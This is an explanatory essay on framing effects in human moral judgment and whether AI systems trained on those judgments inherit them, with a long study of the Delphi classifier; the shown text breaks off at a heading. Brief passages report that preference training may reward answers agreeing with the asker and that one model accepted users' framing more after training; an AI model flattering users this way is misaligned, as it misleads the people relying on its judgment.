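# Framing Effects in AI Systems Trained on Human Moral Judgments

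## What framing effects are and how a machine could learn them

A framing effect occurs when presenting a case differently changes the verdict on it, even though the morally relevant facts are the same. Psychologists have studied these effects in people for more than forty years. They could also arise in AI systems, because many of these systems learn to make moral judgments from human ones. Some train directly on cases that people have labelled right or wrong, and others on vast amounts of writing in which people praise and blame one another. If human verdicts depend partly on wording, a system that learns from them may become sensitive to wording too. It may also be more sensitive than people are, or respond to differences in presentation that don't affect people.

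*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, by Horvath and Wiegmann, describes an online experiment with five cases. In one, Carl stands on a pier and sees a shark swimming toward five swimmers. He can draw the shark toward himself by making loud noises, but a fisherman swimming in its path would die. One group of participants rated their agreement with the claim that Carl should make the noises, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". For the other group, the sentence ended with the fisherman being killed. Both groups had already read that the act would save the five and kill the one, so the ending added no information, but it still shifted laypeople's ratings significantly. Professional moral philosophers showed no significant shift on this case, though they did on one of the others.

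### What counts as a frame

A frame is the way a case or question is presented, such as the choice between "saved" and "killed", as distinct from the facts of the case. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) separates framing from another irrelevant influence, the circumstances of the person judging. A bad smell in the room is one such circumstance. A language model is not in a room, but the text around a case can carry an irrelevant feeling, for instance when a sad, unrelated story precedes the question. Incidental emotion is a feeling, present in the surroundings or the text, that has no bearing on the act being judged.

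The most familiar frames are in the wording of the case. In the best-known example, from 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. As McDonald and colleagues recount, 72% favoured the cautious programme when it was described as saving 200 people, and 22% favoured it when it was described as resulting in 400 deaths. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave all their participants the same dilemmas with the same outcomes, but used a "kill" wording for half of them and a "save" wording for the other half.

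Point of view is a frame as well. A judge might read about a quarrel between flatmates in one flatmate's account, the other's, or a neutral report. Emotional colouring adds feeling to an account without changing the events. It is hard to add only feeling, because a writer who dwells on a victim's tears may also be supplying evidence of harm.

The form of the question and answer can also vary. An experimenter can ask whether an act is wrong or whether it is blameworthy, and can ask for approval or for opposition. A polarity pair is two questions about the same action, one positive ("should he?") and one negative ("should he not?"). Such pairs expose a yes-no bias, the tendency to give the same answer word to both questions, so that the implied verdict changes. The protocol is the rest of the procedure for getting a verdict: the answer options and their order, the position of the instructions,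 and whether reasons come before or after the verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) divides the field in nearly the same way, into what happened, how someone narrates it, and how the experimenter asks for a judgment. In its tests of four language models, changes of protocol flipped more verdicts than any other kind of change.

The definition is hard to apply because it requires the morally relevant facts to stay the same, and people disagree about which facts those are. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, raises this problem for changes in point of view. In one experiment she tabulates, 65% of participants thought it permissible for "you" to divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, while 90% thought it permissible for "John". Demaree-Cotton doubts that this swap is morally irrelevant,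 because participants know a lot about their own motives and abilities and how the killing would affect them afterwards, but know none of this about John. Horvath and Wiegmann tested a similar swap and found no clear effect in either group. Demaree-Cotton also leaves the disease problem out of her count because she considers choosing a programme a different task from judging an act morally.

Different question words raise the same difficulty. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, had 660 people judge identical dilemmas on six scales. Participants judged the act more harshly when asked whether the agent "should" do it, or whether it was the "best action", than when asked whether it was wrong, blameworthy, impermissible or unacceptable. The experimenters also varied whether the act was legal, which affected ratings of impermissibility nearly twice as much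 as any other rating. People seem to take "impermissible" to be partly about the law, so someone who calls an act impermissible but not wrong may have answered two different questions consistently. The differences between terms can also be slight. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, compared four adjectives across 15 short cases, and by Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal's account the overall effect was significant but small.

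Polarity pairs are a cleaner test. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ only in a negation, so the correct relation between the two answers is known in advance, and any departure from it comes from how the model handles the negation. The designer must still rule out a middle position, because someone who thinks either course is permissible can consistently deny both that Carl should make the noises and that he should not.

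### Where a machine's verdicts come from

A moral classifier is a model trained on cases labelled right, wrong or acceptable to predict such labels for new cases. In *Can machines learn morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe how they built one called Delphi. They started with a language model already trained on general text and commonsense questions. They then assembled 1.7 million crowdworkers' judgments of everyday situations. Some of the situations came from an advice column and a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Each example pairs a text with a label. In one format the label is good, bad or "discretionary", meaning up to the individual; in another it is agreement or disagreement with a stated moral judgment.

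During training, the model takes a text as input and assigns probabilities to the possible answers. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the human answer more probable. Delphi's training consisted of about 400,000 such adjustments, each on a batch of 16 examples. The designers' principles influenced the choice of data sets, but the adjustment step uses only texts and labels.

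Training a chat model takes more steps. Developers first train a base model only to predict the next piece of text from the text before it, using a very large collection of writing. That collection contains many unlabelled moral verdicts, in novels, court reports and forum arguments. Developers then fine-tune the model to answer questions, first with example answers and then with people's preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the preferred one more probable. Human judgment therefore influences the model through both the text and the raters, who may prefer an answer for its tone or its agreement with the person asking as much as for its verdict.

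In a rule-following system, by contrast, the verdicts should come from explicit rules, written either as a program or as instructions for a language model to apply. Jiang and colleagues call this the top-down approach. They decided against it for Delphi because they thought that the AI of the time could not follow abstract directives in complicated situations, and that scientists had no standing to choose the principles while society disagrees about them. The first reason is weaker now that chat models routinely work from long written instructions. A rule that counts deaths will return the same answer whether the scenario is worded in terms of people "saved" or "killed", provided that the step that converts the text into numbers is not itself susceptible to framing.

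### Why an imitator should inherit the effect

The reason to expect inheritance lies in what training rewards. Suppose that, for a given text, a share *p* of the human labels are "wrong", and that the model gives "wrong" the probability *q*. The usual penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the human label. The average penalty on this text is therefore

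−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *q* = *p*. The best score goes to the model that reproduces the share of people who give each verdict on that text. No term in the formula refers to the case behind the text. If two texts describe one case and people judge them differently, a model that ignores the difference scores worse than a model that learns it.

In an invented example, 70% of a large group of people call an act wrong when it is described in wording A, but only 45% do in wording B. How a machine judges the act depends on what its training data contained and how it turns probabilities into answers.

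| Training labels | How the model answers | "Wrong" in wording A | "Wrong" in wording B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate labels for A and B | In the learned proportions | 70% | 45% |
| Separate labels for A and B | Always the majority answer | 100% | 0% |
| Labels for A only | In the learned proportions | 70% | Not fixed by the data |
| One pooled set of labels, half from each wording | In the learned proportions | 57.5% | 57.5% |

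A model that imitates people perfectly reproduces their 25-point gap. If the same model is set to output only its most probable answer, that answer reverses between the two framings, because 70% and 45% lie on opposite sides of one half. If the human figures had been 90% and 65%, the gap would still have been 25 points, but the model would have answered "wrong" both times and shown no framing effect.

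Most training data probably contain only one of the wordings, since few collections describe the same act twice. The model's answer to wording B then depends on what it has learned from other texts. In the comments on Horvath and Wiegmann's account, one commenter argued that the difference between "saving" and "killing" is not simply an irrelevant bias, because acts intended to save are typically good and acts intended to kill are typically bad. A reply conceded that this may be a good rule of thumb that fails in certain cases. A statistical learner would find the same link between the words and moral judgments. It could lean toward "wrong" wherever "killed" appears, even in cases where the wording would not change human readers' judgments, and so become sensitive to wording in a way that none of its labellers were.

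Giving both wordings the same pooled label removes the gap. Jiang and colleagues did something similar for grammatical form by labeling both the statement "Change plans if there's a good reason" and the corresponding question "It's okay". They also converted judgments into their opposites, which amounts to training on polarity pairs. For example, the model was trained to agree that it is okay to turn down trips one does not want to attend, and to disagree that it is wrong to do so. These methods cover only the variations that the designers thought of, and Jiang and colleagues don't describe rewriting "saved" as "killed". Pooling also doesn't find the right verdict. The 57.5% figure is an average that depends on the mix of labels, and it would have been 65% with four times as many labels from wording A as from wording B.

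This argument holds exactly only for a perfect learner with unlimited data. Real models learn imperfectly from limited data, and developers fine-tune chat models for other goals besides imitation. The argument gives a reason to look for inherited framing effects, but experiments are needed to determine whether a particular system has them.

### How to test for it

The experimenter holds the case fixed and changes the frame. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict changes. Some verdicts would have changed anyway, because chat models usually choose their words partly at random. So the experimenter also runs the identical prompt a second time. The noise floor is the share of cases in which the verdict changes between those two identical runs.

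In the invented example, a model that answers in the learned proportions will give different verdicts on A and B with probability 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.45, or 52%. Most of this disagreement would occur even if the wording stayed the same. Two runs on wording A disagree 42% of the time, and two runs on wording B disagree 49.5% of the time, for an average noise floor of 45.75%. The frame accounts for the remaining 6.25 points. For a model of this kind, the excess is always the square of the difference between the two probabilities, here 0.25 squared. A raw flip rate therefore overstates the effect of the frame, while the excess over the noise floor makes a 25-point shift look trivial. Running each wording many times and comparing the shares of "wrong" verdicts recovers the 25 points directly.

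To tell an inherited sensitivity from a new one, the experimenter also needs people's verdicts on the same pair. Most human experiments show each participant only one frame, and their results are easy to misread. Demaree-Cotton reasons that if 90% of one group call an act right and 20% of the other group do, there is a 70% chance that a randomly chosen participant would have answered differently under the other frame. McDonald and colleagues deny that a gap between groups gives one person's chance of switching. In the invented example, a gap of 25 points means that at least 25% of people would switch, but the same gap would appear if 55% switched in one direction and 30% in the other, for a total of 85%. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that accurately estimating the extent of the effect requires showing both frames to the same person.

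People may remember the first version of a case when they read the second, but a model in a fresh session does not, so it can answer each version independently and as many times as the experimenter likes. The safest way to compare the model with people is to compare the share of model runs and the share of people that called the act wrong under each wording. Comparing a model's flip rate (how often its answer changes between wordings) with the gap between two human groups would confuse two different quantities.

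A low flip rate does not prove good judgment, since a system that answers "wrong" to everything never flips. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) gives a less artificial example, a language model trained on rewards that it assigned to its own moral arguments. On highly ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options flipped 14.3% of its verdicts before the training and 6.6% afterwards. But the share of answers that accepted the framing in a user's post rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. The share also rose when a larger model judged the same answers.

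## How much framing moves human moral judgment

The size of the framing effect a machine could inherit depends first on the size of the effect in people. In the experiments below, the gap between groups who read different versions of a case ranges from almost nothing to 50 percentage points. The size of the gap depends largely on whether the experimenter varied the wording, the order of the cases or the participants' mood, and on how clear-cut the case was.

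### Lives saved and lives lost

Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem offered a choice between a cautious programme that would save 200 of 600 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. On average, both would save 200 people. Support for the cautious programme fell from 72% when the outcomes were described as lives saved to 22% when they were described as deaths, so most people avoided the gamble in the first case and chose it in the second.

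Petrinovich and O'Neill's dilemmas involve killing more directly. Demaree-Cotton reports that participants were more likely to agree with diverting a runaway trolley from five workmen to one person under the "save" wording than under the "kill" wording. Petrinovich and O'Neill call the wording's influence strong. In a second study, they changed the order of the dilemmas instead. Order affected the answers when all the dilemmas were of one kind, but had no major effect in two other series.

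McDonald and colleagues pooled published experiments to estimate the average effect of positive and negative descriptions. They screened 3,613 articles and kept 109, which reported 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. They converted each result into Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. For experiments that showed each person only one frame, the pooled *d* was 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57).

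A *d* of 0.50 means, roughly, that about 60% of one group would approve and about 40% of the other. This assumes that people's leanings follow a bell curve of the same width in both groups, and that the dividing line between approval and disapproval lies midway between the two averages. By the same reasoning, Tversky and Kahneman's original result of 72% and 22% corresponds to a *d* of about 1.4, much larger than the average of about 0.55 in later experiments with the unmodified disease problem.

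Even 0.50 is probably too high. Small experiments with weak effects were largely missing from the published record, and many results clustered at the threshold for statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues corrected for this with a procedure that adds hypothetical weak results until the small studies scatter evenly around the average. Adding 93 such results lowered *d* to 0.22, which corresponds to about 54% approval in one group and 46% in the other. The correction is only an estimate, because small studies can show larger effects for reasons other than missing results, such as a stronger difference between the two wordings.

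Results varied a lot between experiments around the average. McDonald and colleagues found no significant difference between students and other participants, between online and in-person experiments, or between cases with and without a risk to life. But of about 243 effects in the comparison of scenarios, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from modified versions of it. McDonald and colleagues meant to exclude experiments that asked for a preference instead of a moral judgment, and it is debatable which of these the disease problem asks for. Their average is therefore good evidence about choices between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble, but much weaker evidence about verdicts on lying, cheating or quarrels between friends.

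### The order of the cases, and whether expertise helps

Judging one case can change how people judge the next. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron (1996, described in Demaree-Cotton), a man selling a car from a model year with a known defect lies to the buyer about which year had the problem. Participants rated the lie three times, with the buyer as a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Half started with the stranger and half with the friend. *Order effects in moral judgment* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2012) used five trolley cases in which a man could save several people, though one other person would die. Some participants began with the most acceptable intervention and others with the least.

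Demaree-Cotton tabulates the results of these and other experiments. Each row below compares two groups that read the cases in opposite orders, and gives the percentage of each group that agreed with the same statement.

| Statement | Who judged | One order | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to a friend is worse than lying to a stranger | Haidt and Baron's participants | 88% (stranger first) | 66% (friend first) |
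| Karl should not turn the trolley | Participants of Wiegmann and colleagues | 32% (most acceptable case first) | 68% (least acceptable case first) |
| Karl should not push a man off a footbridge | The same participants | 76% (most acceptable case first) | 80% (least acceptable case first); not significant |
| In a dilemma about a vest, the act and the omission are morally equal | Ethicists with PhDs | 38% (act first) | 17% (omission first) |
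| Killing one person as a means to saving several is worse than killing one as a side effect | Philosophers | 62% (side-effect cases first) | 46% (means cases first) |

The size of the effect varies between cases. In the two rows about Karl, opposition to turning the trolley more than doubled, while opposition to pushing the man barely changed. The exact percentages are uncertain because each order had only 25 participants, but other experiments that Demaree-Cotton cites also found that order did not affect judgments of the footbridge case.

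The last two rows come from a test of the expertise defence. Horvath and Wiegmann describe this as the objection, raised by defenders of philosophical intuition, that findings about laypeople may not apply to trained philosophers. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) compared professional philosophers with two other groups and found order effects of similar size in all three. The last row shows that philosophers' agreement with general principles also depended on which cases they had just judged. When someone forms a principle by reflecting on cases, the order of the cases can therefore affect the principle.

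Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested philosophers on trolley cases and a version of the disease problem. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015) reports that framing and order influenced philosophers no less than they did academics in other fields. Making some participants wait and encouraging them to think about other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effects.

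Philosophers did better in Horvath and Wiegmann's later experiment. According to the lecture notes *Framing Effects*, they were susceptible to the disease framing but may have been less susceptible than laypeople to the other four framings, including the one about Carl and the shark. The notes also describe an experiment by Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020), in which both philosophers and laypeople were more willing to endorse killing one person to save nine when they had five options than when they had six. So philosophical training may protect against some framings, but it does not protect against all of them.

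Philosophical training can even reverse a framing effect. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) used a case in which shooting one captive would save the others. In Demaree-Cotton's tabulation, 19% of non-philosophers thought "you" would be obliged to shoot, and 53% thought "Jim" would be. Among philosophers, the figures were 36% for "you" and 9% for "Jim". If "you" and "Jim" are two frames of one case, an AI system trained to imitate these judgments would learn opposite effects depending on whether they came from philosophers or non-philosophers.

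### How many verdicts change

Demaree-Cotton used such gaps between groups to estimate how often framing changes a verdict. Her table lists 30 statistically significant effects, most of them order effects, with an average gap of about 20 percentage points. She concludes that roughly 80% of the verdicts would have been the same under the other framing. The table leaves out comparisons that showed no significant effect, which would raise this figure, and the disease problem, which would lower it.

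The 80% is the largest share of people who could have stayed the same, because some people may move against the general trend. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested four types of framing by showing both frames to the same people, and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

People also change their answers when the case stays the same. In *How stable are moral judgments*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) summarises an experiment in which people rated how far someone should or should not act in a series of sacrificial dilemmas, where saving some people means harming others. They rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. On average, 49% of the ratings changed at least slightly, and 14% changed enough that a participant made a judgment in one week but not in the other. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, where 1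 would mean a perfect linear match. The researchers tested three explanations and found no evidence for any of them. Some of the change may be measurement error.

The 14% is the share of verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas that people change over about a week even without a framing effect. It does not need to be subtracted from Demaree-Cotton's 20 points, because random changes in both directions largely cancel out in group percentages. It matters when an experimenter shows one person both frames a week apart, since about that many verdicts would change even if the frames had no effect. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* also cites this instability as a problem for researchers who collect people's moral preferences to guide AI systems. They almost always survey people only once, so they may record an answer that the same person would not give again.

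### Disgust and other irrelevant feelings

Several early experiments suggested that disgust can make moral judgments harsher even when its source is unrelated to what is being judged. Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotised people to feel disgust whenever they read a particular ordinary word, then had them judge stories that contained it. Schnall and colleagues (2008) used methods including an unpleasant smell and a dirty room, and Eskine and colleagues (2011) gave participants a bitter drink. In all of these experiments, disgust went with harsher judgments in at least some participants or conditions, but other researchers later failed to find the effect.

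Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled 50 results, including unpublished ones, and found an average effect of *d* = 0.11, about half the corrected figure for positive and negative wording. When they allowed for publication bias, the effect fell to −0.01, practically zero.

Later work has not fully settled the question. *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* describes two experiments. The first, with 87 people, tested whether disgust makes a neutral act seem wrong, and the second, with 510, compared its influence on neutral and wrong acts. The results did not support an effect on either kind of act, and a Bayesian analysis, which can weigh evidence for no effect, found substantial evidence that disgust made no difference. But Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*,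 pooled 101 results and found that disgust intensified moral judgment, with an average effect of 0.40 on a scale very similar to *d*.

Landy and Goodwin's correction shows how much selective publication can inflate such an average, and the experiment with 510 people is large for this field. Together they make a small or absent effect more likely than the early experiments suggested, though researchers could still disagree, given the newer average. Disgust has no established effect on human moral judgment that researchers could expect a machine to reproduce.

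All these experiments changed how the judge felt, but emotional language in the description of a case is more relevant to a system that receives only text. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal summarise earlier work as showing that describing an act in highly emotional language has a significant but subtle effect on how wrong people think it is.

### Do the shifts show that moral judgments are unreliable?

In 2008, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used framing effects to argue against trusting moral intuitions, which he defines as moral beliefs that people hold without inferring them from anything else. He starts from the principle that a belief needs independent support if people form it in circumstances where their beliefs are unreliable and they ought to know this. He argues that framing makes moral intuitions unreliable in many circumstances, and that people ought to know this. He concludes that moral intuitions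 in those circumstances are not justified without support from other beliefs.

Demaree-Cotton accepts the general principle but objects that framing can affect a set of judgments without making them unreliable, since perception also makes mistakes and people still rightly trust it. Reliability depends on how likely the frame is to determine the verdict. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief is unjustified if it is reasonable to give it a 45% probability of error, and Demaree-Cotton's 20% rate of change is far below that. The implied error rate is lower still, because when two equivalent versions lead someone to contradictory verdicts, only one of the verdicts is wrong. If people meet both versions equally often, a 20% rate of change produces a wrong verdict 10% of the time, on top of any errors they would make under either frame.

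She also doubts that the experiments represent moral judgment in general, because most use strange dilemmas that few people have firm views about. Outside morality, framing effects tend to shrink or disappear when people hold strong attitudes, for example about abortion. She expects the same for everyday moral questions but acknowledges that this needs testing.

One weakness in Demaree-Cotton's defence is that real situations may contain several frames at once. If three frames each had an independent 20% chance of determining a verdict, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. She discusses this possibility and replies that nobody had studied how such frames combine. The experiments also could not show whether everyone is susceptible a fifth of the time or a fifth of people are susceptible all the time.

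McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, reply that her survey left out many published studies and that the acceptable amount of unreliability depends on the stakes. An error rate that does no harm in a hypothetical case may be too high in a decision that could break up a family. The two sides disagree less about the data than about how much error is compatible with justified belief, and no experiment can settle that question.

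Daniel Kahneman takes a more radical position, which the *Framing Effects* notes quote: "our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not about substance". If he is right, people have no underlying verdict for a frame to distort or for a machine to recover from their answers. The notes conclude that there is not enough evidence to decide. The stable verdicts on the footbridge case suggest that his claim does not hold for every moral judgment, though their stability has been shown only for changes in order.

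### When the choice of frame carries information

The argument about reliability assumes that the frames are equivalent. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that researchers had not properly worked out what equivalence means. Two descriptions can be logically equivalent, so that each is true whenever the other is, while a speaker's choice between them still tells the listener something. Sher and McKenzie call frames information-equivalent when the speaker's choice of frame tells the listener nothing relevant to the decision. They argue that a change in judgment between frames shows irrationality only if the frames are information-equivalent.

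In a standard example, people rate minced beef more highly when it is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat". The traditional explanation is that "lean" has pleasant associations. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out an alternative, in which shoppers take "75% lean" to imply that beef is usually less lean, and "25% fat" to imply that it is usually less fatty. The labels would then give different information about how the product compares with others, and a sensible shopper would use it. Leong (2017) describes a third possibility, that the label affects which evidence people recall first and therefore how much favourable evidence they recall overall. The shift in ratings is a bias under both this explanation and the traditional one.

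The same reasoning may apply to the disease problem. "200 people will be saved" doesn't say what happens to the other 400, and a reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will survive. Similarly, "400 people will die" could be taken to mean that at least 400 will die. Someone who read the sentences this way would have good reason to prefer the cautious programme in the first version and the gamble in the second. This inference is harder to defend in Carl's case, because participants already knew both outcomes. They might still have taken the ending "being saved" as a hint that the questioner approved of the act.

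Order effects may have a similar explanation. The *Framing Effects* notes cite evidence from Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) that one trolley case can draw attention to part of the causal structure of another. If that part is morally relevant, people who saw the cases in the more revealing order may have noticed it and so had a reason to change their verdict, even though the order itself is irrelevant to what Karl should do.

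McDonald and colleagues consider this defence controversial and say it needs checking case by case. The defence would not change their estimate of how far wording shifts answers, only what the shift means. An experimenter who assigns wordings at random is not trying to tell participants anything, so they can reasonably infer something false from the wording. Such a mistake would be a misunderstanding, which is a different fault from having no stable view about the case.

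The dispute implies a test for calling a machine's shift a mistake. The two versions must state the same morally relevant facts, and the choice of wording must not give a competent reader good reason to infer any others. The two verdicts must also be inconsistent with each other and differ by more than the noise floor. Researchers can check the first requirement by asking people what they infer from each version. They can also tell the model that a coin toss determined the wording, so the model has no reason to read anything into it.

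A carefully written polarity pair can pass this test, but two flatmates' accounts of a quarrel usually fail it because each flatmate chooses what to mention. When a pair passes, close agreement with people does not excuse a model's shift in judgment between the two versions. If the two versions of Carl's case are equivalent in this sense, the laypeople who would have contradicted themselves between them were vulnerable to a mistake, and a model that reproduced their shift would be vulnerable to the same one.

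## Classifiers trained on labelled moral judgments

Delphi is the clearest case of a machine that imitates human moral judgment, because its designers built it to predict how people would judge an action from a short description. They released a preprint and a public demonstration in October 2021, later revised the preprint, and published a journal article in 2025. In its first version, *Delphi* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) called the model's judgments "remarkably robust", meaning that a small edit to a text changed the verdict when it changed the moral situation. Members of the public soon found small edits that changed the verdict without changing anything morally important.

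### The labels Delphi learned from

The training collection, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combines five earlier data sets. In the revised preprint, Jiang and colleagues give the number of examples from each.

| Data set | What people judged | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Everyday actions, in "rules of thumb" such as that it is rude to run a blender at 5am | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | Good and bad actions within short stories | 144,000 |
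| Scruples | Which of two actions is less acceptable | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Whether online posts are offensive | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | Short everyday scenarios with a clear answer | 20,948 |

The total of about 1.7 million examples overstates how many separate judgments people made. Social Chemistry supplies 87% of the examples but contains only 292,000 rules of thumb, so each rule appears about five times on average. The forms include a question, a negated statement and an action with some background added. The designers also varied the grammar ("eating pizza", "ate pizza", "eat pizza"), punctuation and capitalization while keeping the label the same.

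In its free-form mode, Delphi classifies an action as good, discretionary or bad, and in its yes/no mode it agrees or disagrees with a moral statement. Both modes add a short phrase such as "it's rude", but neither gives the share of people who would agree with the judgment.

### How closely it matched people

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) reports that Delphi's verdicts matched people's judgments on 92.8% of items it had not seen in training, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model from 2020. The original preprint gave 92.1% for Delphi and 52.3% for GPT-3.

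The 92.8% and the 60.2% come from different measurements. The table below gives the underlying scores from the revised preprint, in per cent. The automatic scores compare the model's class with the label, counting "good" and "discretionary" as one class. The rater scores are the share of phrases that at least two of three crowdworkers found plausible.

| Model | Free-form, automatic | Yes/no, automatic | Free-form, raters | Yes/no, raters |
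|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 93.5 | 98.0 | 91.2 | 94.3 |
| GPT-3 with 30 worked examples in the prompt | 68.9 | 82.2 | 83.9 | 81.6 |
| GPT-3 with no examples | 52.3 | 68.1 | – | – |
| Always the most common label | 66.1 | 50.0 | – | – |

Delphi's 92.8% equals the average of its two rater scores, while 60.2% equals the average of GPT-3's two automatic scores without examples. Without examples, GPT-3 did worse on free-form items than a rule that always gives the most common label, which suggests that it was not performing the intended task. With 30 examples, GPT-3's average rater score was 82.8%, still ten points below Delphi's. Delphi's accuracy fell to 80.4% when it also had to distinguish "good" from "discretionary".

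High accuracy on held-out items does not show whether framing affects a classifier's verdicts. Suppose that every case comes in two wordings with the same correct answer, and that a model judges 92.8% of the texts in each wording correctly. Its verdict never flips between wordings if its errors fall on the same cases in both, but it flips on 14.4% of cases if the errors fall on entirely different ones.

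A classifier can even get a higher accuracy score on this kind of test by inheriting a framing effect, because the held-out labels come from people who each read one particular wording.

### Changing a verdict and keeping one

Jiang and colleagues argued that Delphi was robust by comparing its judgments of similar texts. Delphi rated "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad. It called throwing a ball okay, throwing a metal ball dangerous and throwing a meatball rude. They also wrote 259 test items by adding or changing context in simple situations. Delphi judged 88.7% of these correctly, compared with 75.4% for GPT-3 with three examples and 72.6% with thirty. They reported that when added context changed people's judgments, Delphi's always changed in the same direction, but the size of the change also matched in only 74.5% of cases.

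In all these pairs, the edit changes a morally relevant fact, so a good judge should change the verdict. A test for framing effects needs pairs in which the edit leaves those facts unchanged, so the verdict should stay the same. A model can pass one kind of test and fail the other. One that always answers "bad" will pass the framing test but miss the difference that fake news makes, while one that reacts to every added word may handle the fake news correctly but change its verdict over an irrelevant adjective.

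The revised preprint contains examples of both kinds.

| First text | Edited text | Should the verdict change? | Delphi's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a friend | Helping a friend spread fake news | Yes | Good, then bad |
| Killing a bear | Killing a bear to save a child | Yes | Wrong, then okay |
| Torturing a cat in secret | Torturing a cat if others don't see it | No | Cruel, then okay |
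| Performing genocide | Performing genocide if it creates jobs | No | Wrong, then okay |
| Practising drums at 12:15pm | Practising drums at 12:30pm | No | Okay, then rude |

The word "ugly" also changed the verdict on killing a bear, though "cute" did not.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the genocide error to a harmless phrase that usually accompanies good actions. The same mechanism could also produce the correct verdict on the bear. "To save a child" and "if it creates jobs" both name a good purpose, and a model that becomes more lenient whenever it finds one will approve of both acts. Judging both correctly requires comparing the purpose with the harm. Delphi rejected exploding a nuclear bomb to save a child, so it may have made some comparison of this kind, but it could also have given "nuclear bomb" a very large negative weight. Correct verdicts on such pairs therefore do not show whether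 a model compared the purpose with the harm or added up associations.

ETHICS, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, makes such shortcuts harder. In three of its five areas of morality (justice, duty and virtue), the test items come in groups of four or five texts that differ only by small edits. A model gets credit only if it judges every text in a group correctly, so it gains little from recognising words that all the texts share.

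Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi further on 100 examples from each area. It then got all four texts right in 55.6% of the justice groups, and in 43.3% on a harder version of the test. T5, the language model Delphi's designers started from, reached 33.9% and 21.1% with the same examples. If errors on the four texts were independent, Delphi would have judged about 86% of single texts correctly, and that figure would have made it look much more reliable at telling similar cases apart.

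These groups still mainly test whether a model notices a difference in meaning. The same scoring could measure framing effects if every text in a group described the same facts and deserved the same verdict. The cases would also need to be harder, because framing effects are probably weakest where nearly everyone agrees. The designers deliberately left divisive subjects such as mercy killing out of the everyday scenarios in ETHICS, the part that Delphi learned from.

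### What users found

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, recount that social media users began posting flawed answers almost as soon as the Delphi demonstration opened. Journalists then reported such answers too. In *The New York Times*, Cade Metz described a test in which the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked Delphi whether he should kill one person to save 100 others. Delphi's answer was yes, but it changed to no when he raised the number to 101.

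The edit alters a fact, so this is not strictly a framing effect. But saving one more life can only strengthen the case for the act. Someone could consistently refuse to kill whatever the number, or require a minimum number of lives saved, but nobody with either view would approve at 100 and object at 101, so Delphi's answers followed neither. Delphi probably did not inherit this reversal from its labellers, although only people's answers to the same two questions could establish that. Jiang and colleagues write that Delphi sometimes makes mistakes that people rarely make.

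An anecdote can refute a claim that a model is always consistent, but it does not show how often the model fails. By the time of the revised preprint, the public had sent Delphi more than four million queries. If one query in a thousand had exposed a fault, users would have seen more than 4,000 faults, and people tend to share the most absurd ones.

The designers responded by changing the website to make clear that Delphi was a research demonstration and updating the software to prevent racist and sexist verdicts. They also selected 78,131 user queries, many about gender, race or other identities, and had at least three annotators check Delphi's answer to each. They then trained a new version, Delphi+, on the original data plus these corrections.

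To test whether Delphi's verdicts depend on the group mentioned, its developers combined 38 statements of human rights with 213 descriptions of people, such as "women" or "homeless people". Since everyone has these rights, swapping one group for another should never change the verdict. Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3% of about 8,000 combinations, and Delphi+ in 0.7%. Delphi's failure rate was higher, at 6.1%, for descriptions of social and economic status, such as "poor people". Unlike anecdotes, this test gives a failure rate, but only for one kind of irrelevant change.

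The designers then changed "have the right" to "should have the right", and Delphi's failures fell from 1.3% to 0.2%. This large drop may not be a framing effect, because the two wordings can differ in meaning. "Poor people have the right to own property" could be a claim about how the law or society treats poor people now. Jiang and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that Delphi distinguishes the world as it is from the world as people want it to be. The wording clearly affected the answers, but this experiment cannot show that the effect was a mistake.

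### Whether better accuracy would help

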